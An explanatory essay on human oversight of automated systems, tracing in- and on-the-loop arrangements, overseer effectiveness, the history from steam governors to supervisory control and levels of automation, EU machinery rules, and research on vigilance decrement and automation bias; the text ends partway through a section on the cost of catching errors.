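# Human oversight of automated processes: its history and its adoption in AI regulation

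## What does human oversight of an automated process mean?

Human oversight means that a person monitors an automated system and can judge its output and intervene. This person is called the overseer or, in industrial settings, usually the operator. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). People supervised automatic machinery, aircraft and trading systems long before lawmakers required anyone to supervise AI, as the European Union now does for high-risk systems under Article 14 of its 2024 AI Act. The term covers very different jobs, from the clerk who signs every decision before it goes out to the auditor who reads a sample of decisions a year later.

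### Automation and the control loop

Automation means having a machine or computer program carry out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise perform. Control engineers classify automatic systems by whether they measure their own results. Open-loop control follows a preset course without measuring the result. A toaster on a timer, for example, heats for two minutes whether the bread went in frozen or already brown. Closed-loop control feeds a measurement of the result back to the controller, which adjusts its action to bring the result closer to a target. The loop is this path from output back to input. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warm enough.

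A closed loop corrects only what it measures, and only towards the target it was given. If a thermostat's sensor hangs above a radiator, the room stays cold even though the device works as built. A person who watches both the room and the device can notice this, which adds an outer loop around the inner one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models human oversight as this kind of outer loop. Overseers monitor the task, assess its risks against the goals of the oversight, decide whether to intervene, and then watch what their intervention changed. The paper also defines oversight as deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them, and it judges success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

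The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a shorter definition. In its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), oversight means that at least one human operator monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The system need not contain any AI, so the definition covers a program that applies fixed rules to benefit claims as well as a machine-learning model.

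### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a bank has a program that scores each loan applicant on income, debts and repayment record, then outputs "approve" or "refuse". The bank can run the same program under three arrangements.

With a human in the loop, the program only recommends a decision. A loan officer opens the file, looks at the recommendation and presses a button to approve or refuse. If the officer does nothing, the file sits in the queue and the applicant gets no answer.

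With a human on the loop, the program decides, and the officer watches the day's decisions on a screen and can hold or reverse any of them. If the officer does nothing, the decisions stand and the program's letters go out at the end of the day.

With the human out of the loop, the program decides and sends the letter, and nobody has the job of watching or stepping in. People have still shaped the result, because they chose the data and set the score below which the bank refuses. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that humans design automated systems, select their inputs and act on their conclusions, even where no human handles the individual case.

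Asking what happens when the person does nothing is a better test than the spatial metaphor. Baum and Laux (2026) base their distinction on this test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a required approval a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision without it, and a veto a "switch", because it can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A required sign-off remains a gate even when it has become routine. Older scales of automation levels put approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only slightly in how much authority the machine has, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind. At the bank, an absent or overloaded officer delays loans when in the loop but lets mistakes through when on the loop.

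A person can also intervene after the program has decided, or before. An officer who reads the week's refusals on Friday, after the letters have gone, cannot change those letters but can have the program corrected for the following week. Someone can also set limits in advance, for instance by barring the program from deciding any loan above a certain sum, and revise them as results come in. Baum and Laux count both as on-the-loop involvement. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their distinction and predicts that setting such limits in advance will become more common as AI systems act more autonomously. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. That arrangement can handle large volumes of decisions, but the people overseeing it notice harm to an individual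 late. The book advises combining arrangements according to the stakes, which for the bank might mean an officer in the loop for mortgages and on the loop for small loans.

The term "human in the loop" has no settled meaning. Crootof and colleagues define it as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes many people whom others would describe as "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes the confusion partly to the term's history. In aviation, the human in the loop was there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human's role was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning it was to supply feedback for training.

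Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to travel to the requested floor, it has had no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The same ambiguity affects credit decisions. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A bank officer may therefore be in the loop for the loan decision while nobody is in the loop for the score that largely determines it.

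### What an overseer needs

An officer who clicks "approve" on three hundred files a day without reading them is in the loop but does not oversee the process. Baum and Laux use the word "overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor and intervene and is in a position to do so. They also hold that only a person on the loop can be an overseer, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of what needs overseeing. The EDPS does not make this distinction, and for an officer who reads every file carefully, the dispute seems to be mostly about wording. It has some substance when the officer also has a sales target, because the officer then has a stake in the process they are checking.

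Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer the most exact account of what makes an overseer effective. They name four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that the person can actually change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk;
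- self-control, meaning that the person can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a mind-numbing job can prevent;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. On this account, a person who has the first three is morally responsible for what happens, so an employer cannot fairly blame an overseer who lacks power or knowledge.

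The loan officer needs to see not only the score but also what went into it and how reliable it is, in a form that makes problems noticeable. The officer also needs competence. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition only because it works through the other conditions. Someone who understands lending is more likely to spot a bad refusal and to know what to do about it. In the Basque Country, police and judges use a program that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret the scores and in some instances simply followed them.

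Lack of time can undermine more than one condition for oversight. An officer who has only a few seconds per file cannot learn what it contains, and if the window for an override closes too quickly, the officer also loses the power to act. An organisation can also grant authority on paper but withhold it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

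The means of intervention also has to work. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that everyone ignores by default. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used a grading algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower marks than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, which is close to the second kind of pseudo-option.

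Good tools do not make oversight effective if the overseer's employer rewards the wrong thing. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without proper review while working under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, though the fault lay largely with the intentions of management.

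### What the person is there to do

Laws that place people in automated processes rarely state why. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for these people, and one person may fill several.

The most obvious purpose of human oversight is to correct errors. A loan officer, for example, might catch a program that misreads a salary, scores an applicant correctly by its own rules but misses that her income dipped only because of parental leave, or marks down a whole district because past lenders avoided it. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and began to garnish wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, the error rate was still very high, at 44 percent. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean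 measure of what the reviewers contributed.

A person can also keep a system going, or stop it safely, when the automation fails. Crootof and colleagues call this resilience and give the example of a pilot who takes over when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive. At the bank, the officer could process applications by hand when the program goes down.

Other roles concern the people affected by a decision. A human can give reasons for the decision, which lets the applicant accept or contest it. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whose work Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although it mattered far more to them whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from a third party. Some scholars also argue that letting a machine settle something important about a person violates their dignity by treating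 them as an object. The strong form of this argument holds that human involvement is valuable in itself. The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human for what they do, such as listening to an applicant's circumstances. A human may also serve as an interface, entering the applicant's details and translating the result without influencing it.

A person may also be there to bear responsibility. This is fair when they have the information, time and power to decide. When they do not, they become what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for a system that others designed. US safety investigators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. The "stand-in" is a similar role, in which a person's presence mainly shows that somebody did something about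 the risks of automation. The two remaining roles have little to do with the quality of decisions. People can add friction to slow down a dangerously fast process, or they can be "warm bodies", kept on to preserve their jobs.

What an overseer needs depends on which of these roles the law assigns. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the outcome. One who only explains decisions must understand how the program reached them but needs no power to change them, and a liability sponge need only be present.

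### Oversight by institutions

Some faults show up only across many decisions. An officer who handles forty applications a day is unlikely to notice that the program refuses one group of applicants twice as often as another with similar finances, but someone who compares a year's decisions can notice it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or managers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces law and contracts. Auditors and regulators mostly oversee the system as a whole rather than individual cases. They can also provide independence that front-line staff lack, for example where the officer who runs the process is the only person available to oversee it.

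Green (2022) proposes shifting the main responsibility for oversight from individuals to institutions. Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for harm. Under the proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. That justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could adopt the system. People could still oversee individual decisions, but anyone who wants to rely on that oversight would have to show that it works.

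### Is oversight the same as control?

Scholars disagree about whether human oversight includes control. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a "control and safety layer" that includes the power to halt or override an output. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that writers on AI policy routinely conflate control with oversight. They define control as operational activity before or during a system's use that aims to prevent failures. Oversight, in their usage, either belongs to management and policy or comes after the event, and it often works by detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid them. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm must therefore work through some form of control.

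The boundary between oversight and control is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector at the end of an automated production line, whom a company may describe as overseeing the line or as one component of a larger controlled system. They leave that choice to management, provided that it states what the supervision is for and how it achieves this. They also recognise an "active oversight" in which a person monitors in real time and steps in. This closely resembles control, but they distinguish the two by saying that the monitoring triggers a control. In the bank example, watching the screen would then be oversight and the hold button a control. The definitions of the EDPS and of Gaube and colleagues make both part of the same job, so an officer with no hold button or other way to intervene is not exercising oversight.

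## How did machine operators become supervisors?

Operators became supervisors one task at a time, as devices took over the constant adjustments and people came to set targets and watch the machines. The change began with steam power, more than a century before anyone connected a computer to a machine.

### From the steam valve to the control room

The speed of an early steam engine changed with its load. If mill workers disconnected a few looms, the engine raced until somebody partly closed the steam valve. In 1788 James Watt automated this adjustment with a centrifugal governor, a device that millwrights already used in windmills. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The governor is a closed loop, like the thermostat, and it meant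 that nobody had to stand at the valve.

An attendant still had to look after the boiler. He fed the fire, read the pressure gauge and kept the water high enough, because a boiler that ran low could overheat and burst. A safety valve let out steam above a set pressure, but an attendant who wanted more power could weight it down. The attendant therefore did some work by hand, watched an engine that regulated itself, and backed up a safety device that he could also override.

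The railways reversed this relation by having a machine monitor the person. On a steam locomotive, a fireman rode beside the driver and could act if the driver collapsed. Electric trains needed no fireman, so designers added the dead man's control, a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold down. If the driver lets go, the equipment cuts the power and applies the brakes.

But the device detects only pressure. In 2003 a commuter train derailed at Waterfall, south of Sydney, killing seven people. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a heart attack and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. The guard had an emergency brake but did not use it. Many trains now also carry a vigilance device, which stops the train unless the driver responds to a light or buzzer at intervals. This is a better test, but it still shows only that the driver can press a button.

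In refineries, chemical works and power stations, operators used to walk among the vessels, reading gauges and turning valves. Instruments that sent readings through pipes or wires let plant owners gather the gauges on one panel, and the operators moved into a control room. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, dates the next change to the late 1950s, when computers began to intervene in the control loops. An operator who had spent the shift holding a tank at a set level now entered the level and monitored the result. One person could look after far more equipment, but could no longer hear or smell the plant from the control room.

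### Fitts's list

Around 1950, American air traffic controllers had too many aircraft for the available runways. They held arriving planes in stacks and usually moved only one at a time down to the next altitude, so delays occasionally lasted several hours. The government's Air Navigation Development Board wanted a new system and paid a group of psychologists to plan research on how to divide the work in it between people and machines. Their report was *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), which Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited and wrote with nine co-authors.

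They described four possible futures: full automation, automation with human monitors, semi-automatic equipment with people performing the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. To help choose among them, they listed what people and machines each did better. People were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

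The paper that presented the list rated part of its own material as little better than informed opinion, and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. Machine learning has since made several of the list's entries for humans out of date, including pattern perception and induction.

The same chapter makes a claim that matters more for oversight than the famous list. Fitts and his co-authors believed that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors", because long inactivity makes people bored and inattentive. They also thought that a person could not take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For instance, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their precedent was the railways, where people kept the traffic moving and automatic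 equipment was mostly responsible for preventing collisions. Their view was as much a hypothesis as a finding. They asked for surveys of power plants and military lookout posts to test it, and the report's foreword predicted disagreement.

Later engineers often used Fitts's list to divide up work, giving each task to people or machines depending on which did it better. Nehemiah Jordan pointed out in 1963 that anyone who can describe a human task precisely enough to compare it with a machine's performance can probably build a machine to do it. Engineers who divide work this way therefore tend to design people out of the system. Fitts himself had written in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all.

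A different objection is that reassigning a task changes the work that remains. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was. The 1951 report contains an example of such a change, one that no comparison of human and machine abilities would have predicted. Control centres had recently installed new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. The assistant could therefore give less help and learned little of the controller's job, and the authorities might have to open special schools to teach what people had previously learned at work.

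I think the list survives these criticisms as a rough description of what engineers tend to automate.

 It says much less about what the remaining human job will be like.

### Supervisory control

Sheridan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the question through undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that carry cameras and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and some were dying in the North Sea oilfields, but no robot could do the work unaided.

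Steering a distant arm by hand works badly when signals are delayed. An underwater vehicle without a cable communicates by sound, which travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, a command takes two seconds to arrive, and the operator sees its effect at least two seconds later. An operator who keeps making corrections before seeing the effect of the last one will overshoot. Operators learn to make a small movement, wait for the result and then move again, which is safe but very slow. Radio signals to the Moon and back have a similar delay of over two and a half seconds.

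Under supervisory control, a person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the task. The computer is located near the remote arm, so it can read the arm's sensors and correct its movements without delay. The operator sends an instruction such as "remove that nut" and waits for the result. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from what happened.

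In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan tested supervisory manipulation with a system called SUPERMAN. To remove a nut, the operator moved the mechanical hand to it, lined the hand up and gave a signal. The computer then turned the nut half a revolution and pulled back to test whether it was free. If it was not, the computer reversed the hand and repeated the cycle. The computer took over the steps that a programmer could specify, leaving the operator the unpredictable task of finding the nut.

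The experiments compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control on six tasks, including fetching a tool, sorting samples and digging. Supervisory control did better than three of the manual kinds. The fourth, an arm that copied the operator's hand movements and let the operator feel the forces on it, was slightly faster but led to more errors. These experiments involved no signal delay. Brooks and Sheridan expected supervisory control to have a larger advantage with a delay, but had not yet tested this. Four of the tasks had only three subjects, and the other two had only one. The experienced subject was Brooks himself.

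Letting the operator intervene required additional engineering, because the handle and the remote arm were usually in different positions when the operator took back control. The software had to resolve this mismatch before manual control could resume.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from full human control to full machine control. The table applies the scale, in the simplified wording of later versions, to an overheating chemical tank.

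| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator works out a response and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options, such as more coolant, less feed or a shutdown |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one: cut the feed |
| 5 | Cuts the feed if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator thirty seconds to veto, then cuts the feed |
| 7 | Cuts the feed, then informs the operator |
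| 8 | Cuts the feed and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Cuts the feed and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Selects and carries out a response, ignoring the operator |

The human is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. The veto at level 6 is of little use if diagnosing the fault takes longer than the thirty seconds allowed. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's control over the tank stays the same, and only what the operator finds out changes. The scale therefore uses a single number for both who acts and how much the operator knows.

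It also leaves out which parts of the task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation. At the tank, acquiring information means measuring temperature and pressure, and analysing it means predicting when the tank will reach a dangerous temperature. Selecting a decision means choosing to cut the feed, and implementing it means moving the valve. A plant could automate the measuring and predicting almost completely while leaving the choice to the operator. The paper's premise is that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, so its main test of a design is the effect on human performance, followed by reliability and cost.

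*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, had already offered some evidence that it matters which stage of a task is automated. Thirty people ran a simulated control task. Automating the implementation stage helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer did that stage themselves recovered less well when it failed.

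Industry adopted the levels widely, with mixed results. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces several of the scales used for ships, along with the six-level scale for cars. The certification company Bureau Veritas uses the four stages, but the system performs all four in both of its two highest degrees. Those degrees differ in whether the crew is always told what the system did or is told only in an emergency, and that difference is the one that matters to an overseer. The American Bureau of Shipping built its scale on Sheridan's. It applies the label "human in the loop" to ships whose computers act unless someone vetoes the action, or act and report afterwards, which most writers on oversight would call "on the loop".

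A task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels. It reasoned, in a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, that a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own changing division of labour, so no single level describes the vehicle. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels cannot always be ranked. A machine can be barely competent but have wide freedom to act, or highly competent but tightly restricted, as NASA's early Mars rovers were because engineers feared an expensive mistake. The levels also give designers little help with teamwork, such as making a machine's next action predictable to the person beside it.

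In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan defends the scale by saying that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the scale as design guidance. That seems fair to the 1978 report, but it does not help a regulator who writes a level into a rule and assumes that the number determines what the human can do. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, describes a similar mistake in legislation and court rulings. Lawmakers look at what the automation can do and then insert or remove a person. In her five case studies, this left the value they wanted to protect more exposed or their goal further away.

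### The emergency stop in machinery law

Machinery law focused more on physical design, setting requirements for what manufacturers built. The European Community's first Machinery Directive, in 1989, required emergency stops on most machines, and its 2006 successor, Directive 2006/42/EC, specifies how they must work. The control must be easy to see and quick to reach. It must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Pressing it must trigger a stop command that lasts until someone deliberately releases the control, and releasing it must not restart the machine. International standards also specify a red button on a yellow background.

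A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor can press the emergency stop button without understanding the control program, which is the button's great strength as a form of oversight. However, the machine must have a safe state to stop in. Cutting all power at once could make a magnetic crane drop its load, so standards also allow a controlled stop, in which the machine brakes under power before the supply is cut. The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and treats the button as a back-up to guards and other protection, not a substitute for them.

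Unlike an emergency stop, which somebody must activate, a dead man's control stops the machine when the operator fails to act. Industrial robots often have both. A technician who teaches a robot its movements from inside the safety fence holds a three-position switch that lets the robot move only in the middle position. The robot stops if the technician either lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

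Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the directive in January 2027, extends these rules to machines that drive themselves around a site, such as robotic tractors and warehouse vehicles. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work without constant interaction from an operator. The person responsible for supervising such a machine is its "supervisor", and the "supervisory function" is remote surveillance that need not be continuous. Because the supervisor may not be watching, the machine must send an alert when a dangerous situation has arisen or is about to arise.

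This supervisor has a narrower job than Sheridan's. The supervisory function lets them start or stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position and state, but only while they can see its working area, directly or through cameras. They cannot use it to teach the machine a new task. For control systems that change their own behaviour through learning, the regulation also requires that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space and that people be able to correct it at all times. The EU AI Act has a related stop requirement for high-risk AI systems.

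Where the regulation requires a supervisory function, the machine must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. This revives the principle of the dead man's control and has the same weakness as the pedal at Waterfall, because the connection can be active when nobody is paying attention.

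## Why is it hard to supervise a machine that usually works?

A pedal or a radio link can confirm that a supervisor is present, but not that the supervisor is following what the machine does. In the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation of why attention and skill decline in such a job. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she argued that automating most of a process can make the operator's remaining work harder, and that the operator matters more as the control system becomes more advanced.

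### What automation leaves behind

Designers who regard operators as slow and unreliable try to replace them with automation. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit a person. In a chemical plant, these might include starting up the process, dealing with abnormal conditions, and noticing that the controller has gone wrong.

Operators lose their manual skill when a machine does the work. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots again. After years of watching an automatic controller, an expert may have become a beginner again. By the time that person takes over, something has usually gone wrong, and handling it takes more skill than normal running does. Clumsy corrections also make the fault harder to diagnose, because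 a swinging needle may mean a broken valve or merely a bad adjustment.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later recruits would never acquire those skills. An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator responding to an alarm has to act before finding out what the plant has been doing.

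The operator now monitors the computer instead of doing the work it took over. Bainbridge argued that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following fully specified rules correctly, because it works faster than a person and takes more variables into account. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking it. This last point is weaker when the person knows something the computer does not, such as when a loan officer learns that an applicant's income dipped because of parental leave.

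A working controller can also hide a fault. Suppose a cooling pipe slowly clogs. The controller opens the coolant valve a little further each hour, which keeps the temperature on target. The operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Fitts's list included gradual degradation of performance as a human strength. Bainbridge did not want computers to imitate this, because an operator is more likely to notice a system that fails obviously.

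She described the resulting job as "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where operators working at night would take over and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

### The vigilance decrement

Much of this was reasoning from scattered studies and plant experience. Research that began in the Second World War gave firmer support to the claim about monitoring. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. According to Noyes's short history of the subject, radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts.

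Shalev describes Mackworth's laboratory version of the task in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in every twenty minutes it jumped a double step, and participants had to report each jump. Some people watched for two hours without a break, and others for one hour or for two half-hours separated by a rest. They missed more jumps after the first thirty minutes, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the session. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour rest restored performance completely.

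Bainbridge cited Mackworth as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which little happens for more than about half an hour. This overstates the data. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a fall in detection of about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline afterwards. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which people detected between about 67 and 85 percent of signals at the start and 10 to 20 percentage points fewer by the end of the watch. So people miss many signals of this kind from the start, but still catch most of them after they tire. Signals in these experiments also came about thirty times an hour, far more often than most overseers meet an error, and people detect a smaller share of signals when they are rarer.

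Psychologists still disagree about why watchers' performance declines. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or their attention may lapse for stretches of time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one recent experiment that found all three, and later ones in which only the demand for stronger evidence and the lapses reliably predicted the decline.

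When faults are rare, it is partly reasonable for an observer to want stronger evidence before reporting one. Let *p* be the share of cases that contain a fault, and suppose a false alarm is as bad as a miss. To minimize the total harm from both errors, the observer should report a fault only when the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a fault as without one. That threshold is 9 if one case in ten is faulty and 999 if one in a thousand is. A sensible person watching a more reliable machine therefore intervenes less readily and misses a larger share of the remaining faults. An employer can offset this by making clear that a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls from 999 to about 10.

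### Complacency, automation bias and loss of situation awareness

Unlike Mackworth's participants, an overseer has help from a machine, which adds further ways to fail. Writers on oversight often treat these as the same. The example of the overheating chemical tank shows how they differ.

Complacency is a failure to look. The alarm has always worked, so the operator stops checking the temperature gauge and attends to something else.

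Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. An operator who cuts the feed because the alarm sounds, although the gauge reads normal, makes an error of commission. An operator who does nothing because the alarm is silent, although the gauge shows the tank overheating, makes an error of omission.

Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator can lose it even while watching the panel and distrusting the automation. For example, an operator who sees that a tank is hot, but does not know how long it has been warming or what the controller has already tried, cannot tell whether there are thirty seconds or ten minutes left to act.

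Complacency and automation bias overlap, since an operator who has stopped looking will also make errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, also treats them as overlapping, with attention central to both.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, the people with a constant routine were much worse than the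 others at noticing the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a routine with a constantly low detection rate, so the constancy of the rate seems to have impaired their monitoring at least as much as its level did.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is hard to explain if overseers fail because they are bored. Mackworth's watchers had too little to do, whereas these participants neglected to check the automation when they had other work. An employer who fills an overseer's quiet hours with extra duties may relieve the boredom but cause the overseer to check the automation less.

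### An aid that helps and misleads

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students used a desktop flight simulator, where they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid missed six of the hundred events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

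Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65 percent of the time, even though the correct reading was on their screen.

The aided students did better overall, though accounts of the experiment often leave this out. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives averages of 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about six fewer on the other twelve. On these figures, the aid is worth having unless a mistake on one of those twelve does nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88. In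 a cockpit or a benefits office, it may well do more harm than that.

The aid was right on 88 events out of 100, so the students working with it were barely more accurate than the aid alone. They made up for some of its failures but got wrong a similar number of events that it had announced correctly.

The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students did make fewer errors if they thought the aid gave bad instructions more often, but they made more if they felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges. Telling overseers that a system makes mistakes may therefore achieve little if they still think catching those mistakes is the system's job.

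Professional pilots in a more realistic simulator behaved much like the students, who had little to lose in a laboratory. According to Aviation Today, the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify doing so. Real accidents have involved the same kinds of failure.

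### Which tasks should people keep?

If people lose skill and awareness when they hand work over to a machine, they might keep both by continuing to do part of it. Endsley and David Kaber's 1999 experiment supports this, since people recovered better from failures when they had been performing the actions themselves.

Less intuitively, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* also found that having the computer choose among the options lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly. Having the person and computer draw up the options together was significantly worse than leaving that step to either alone. Whether sharing a task with a computer helps evidently depends partly on which steps the person keeps.

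This is a problem for the usual way of keeping a human in the loop, where the computer gathers and analyses the information and recommends a decision for a person to approve. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) count both passive monitoring and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop performance. A loan officer who must sign every decision can therefore meet a legal requirement for human involvement but still be too little involved to maintain their skill.

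One simulated control task cannot settle how to design a benefits office, where carrying out a decision may only mean sending a letter. The nearest equivalent to hands-on control there is probably for staff to work out some cases from the file before they see the machine's recommendation. Later experiments in several fields have broadly confirmed that more automation improves routine results but worsens performance when the automation fails. They suggest that these losses grow most when a machine goes from analysing information to selecting the action, so designers may need to be careful at an earlier stage than the 1999 results imply.

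### What it costs to catch an error

When errors are rare, even an overseer who stays alert must review many correct cases to find each one. Suppose a system makes one error in 1,000 cases, and an overseer reviews 50,000 cases a year at two minutes each. The review takes 1,667 hours, roughly one full-time job. The system makes 50 errors, and if the overseer catches half of them, the overseer spends about 67 hours of review per error caught.

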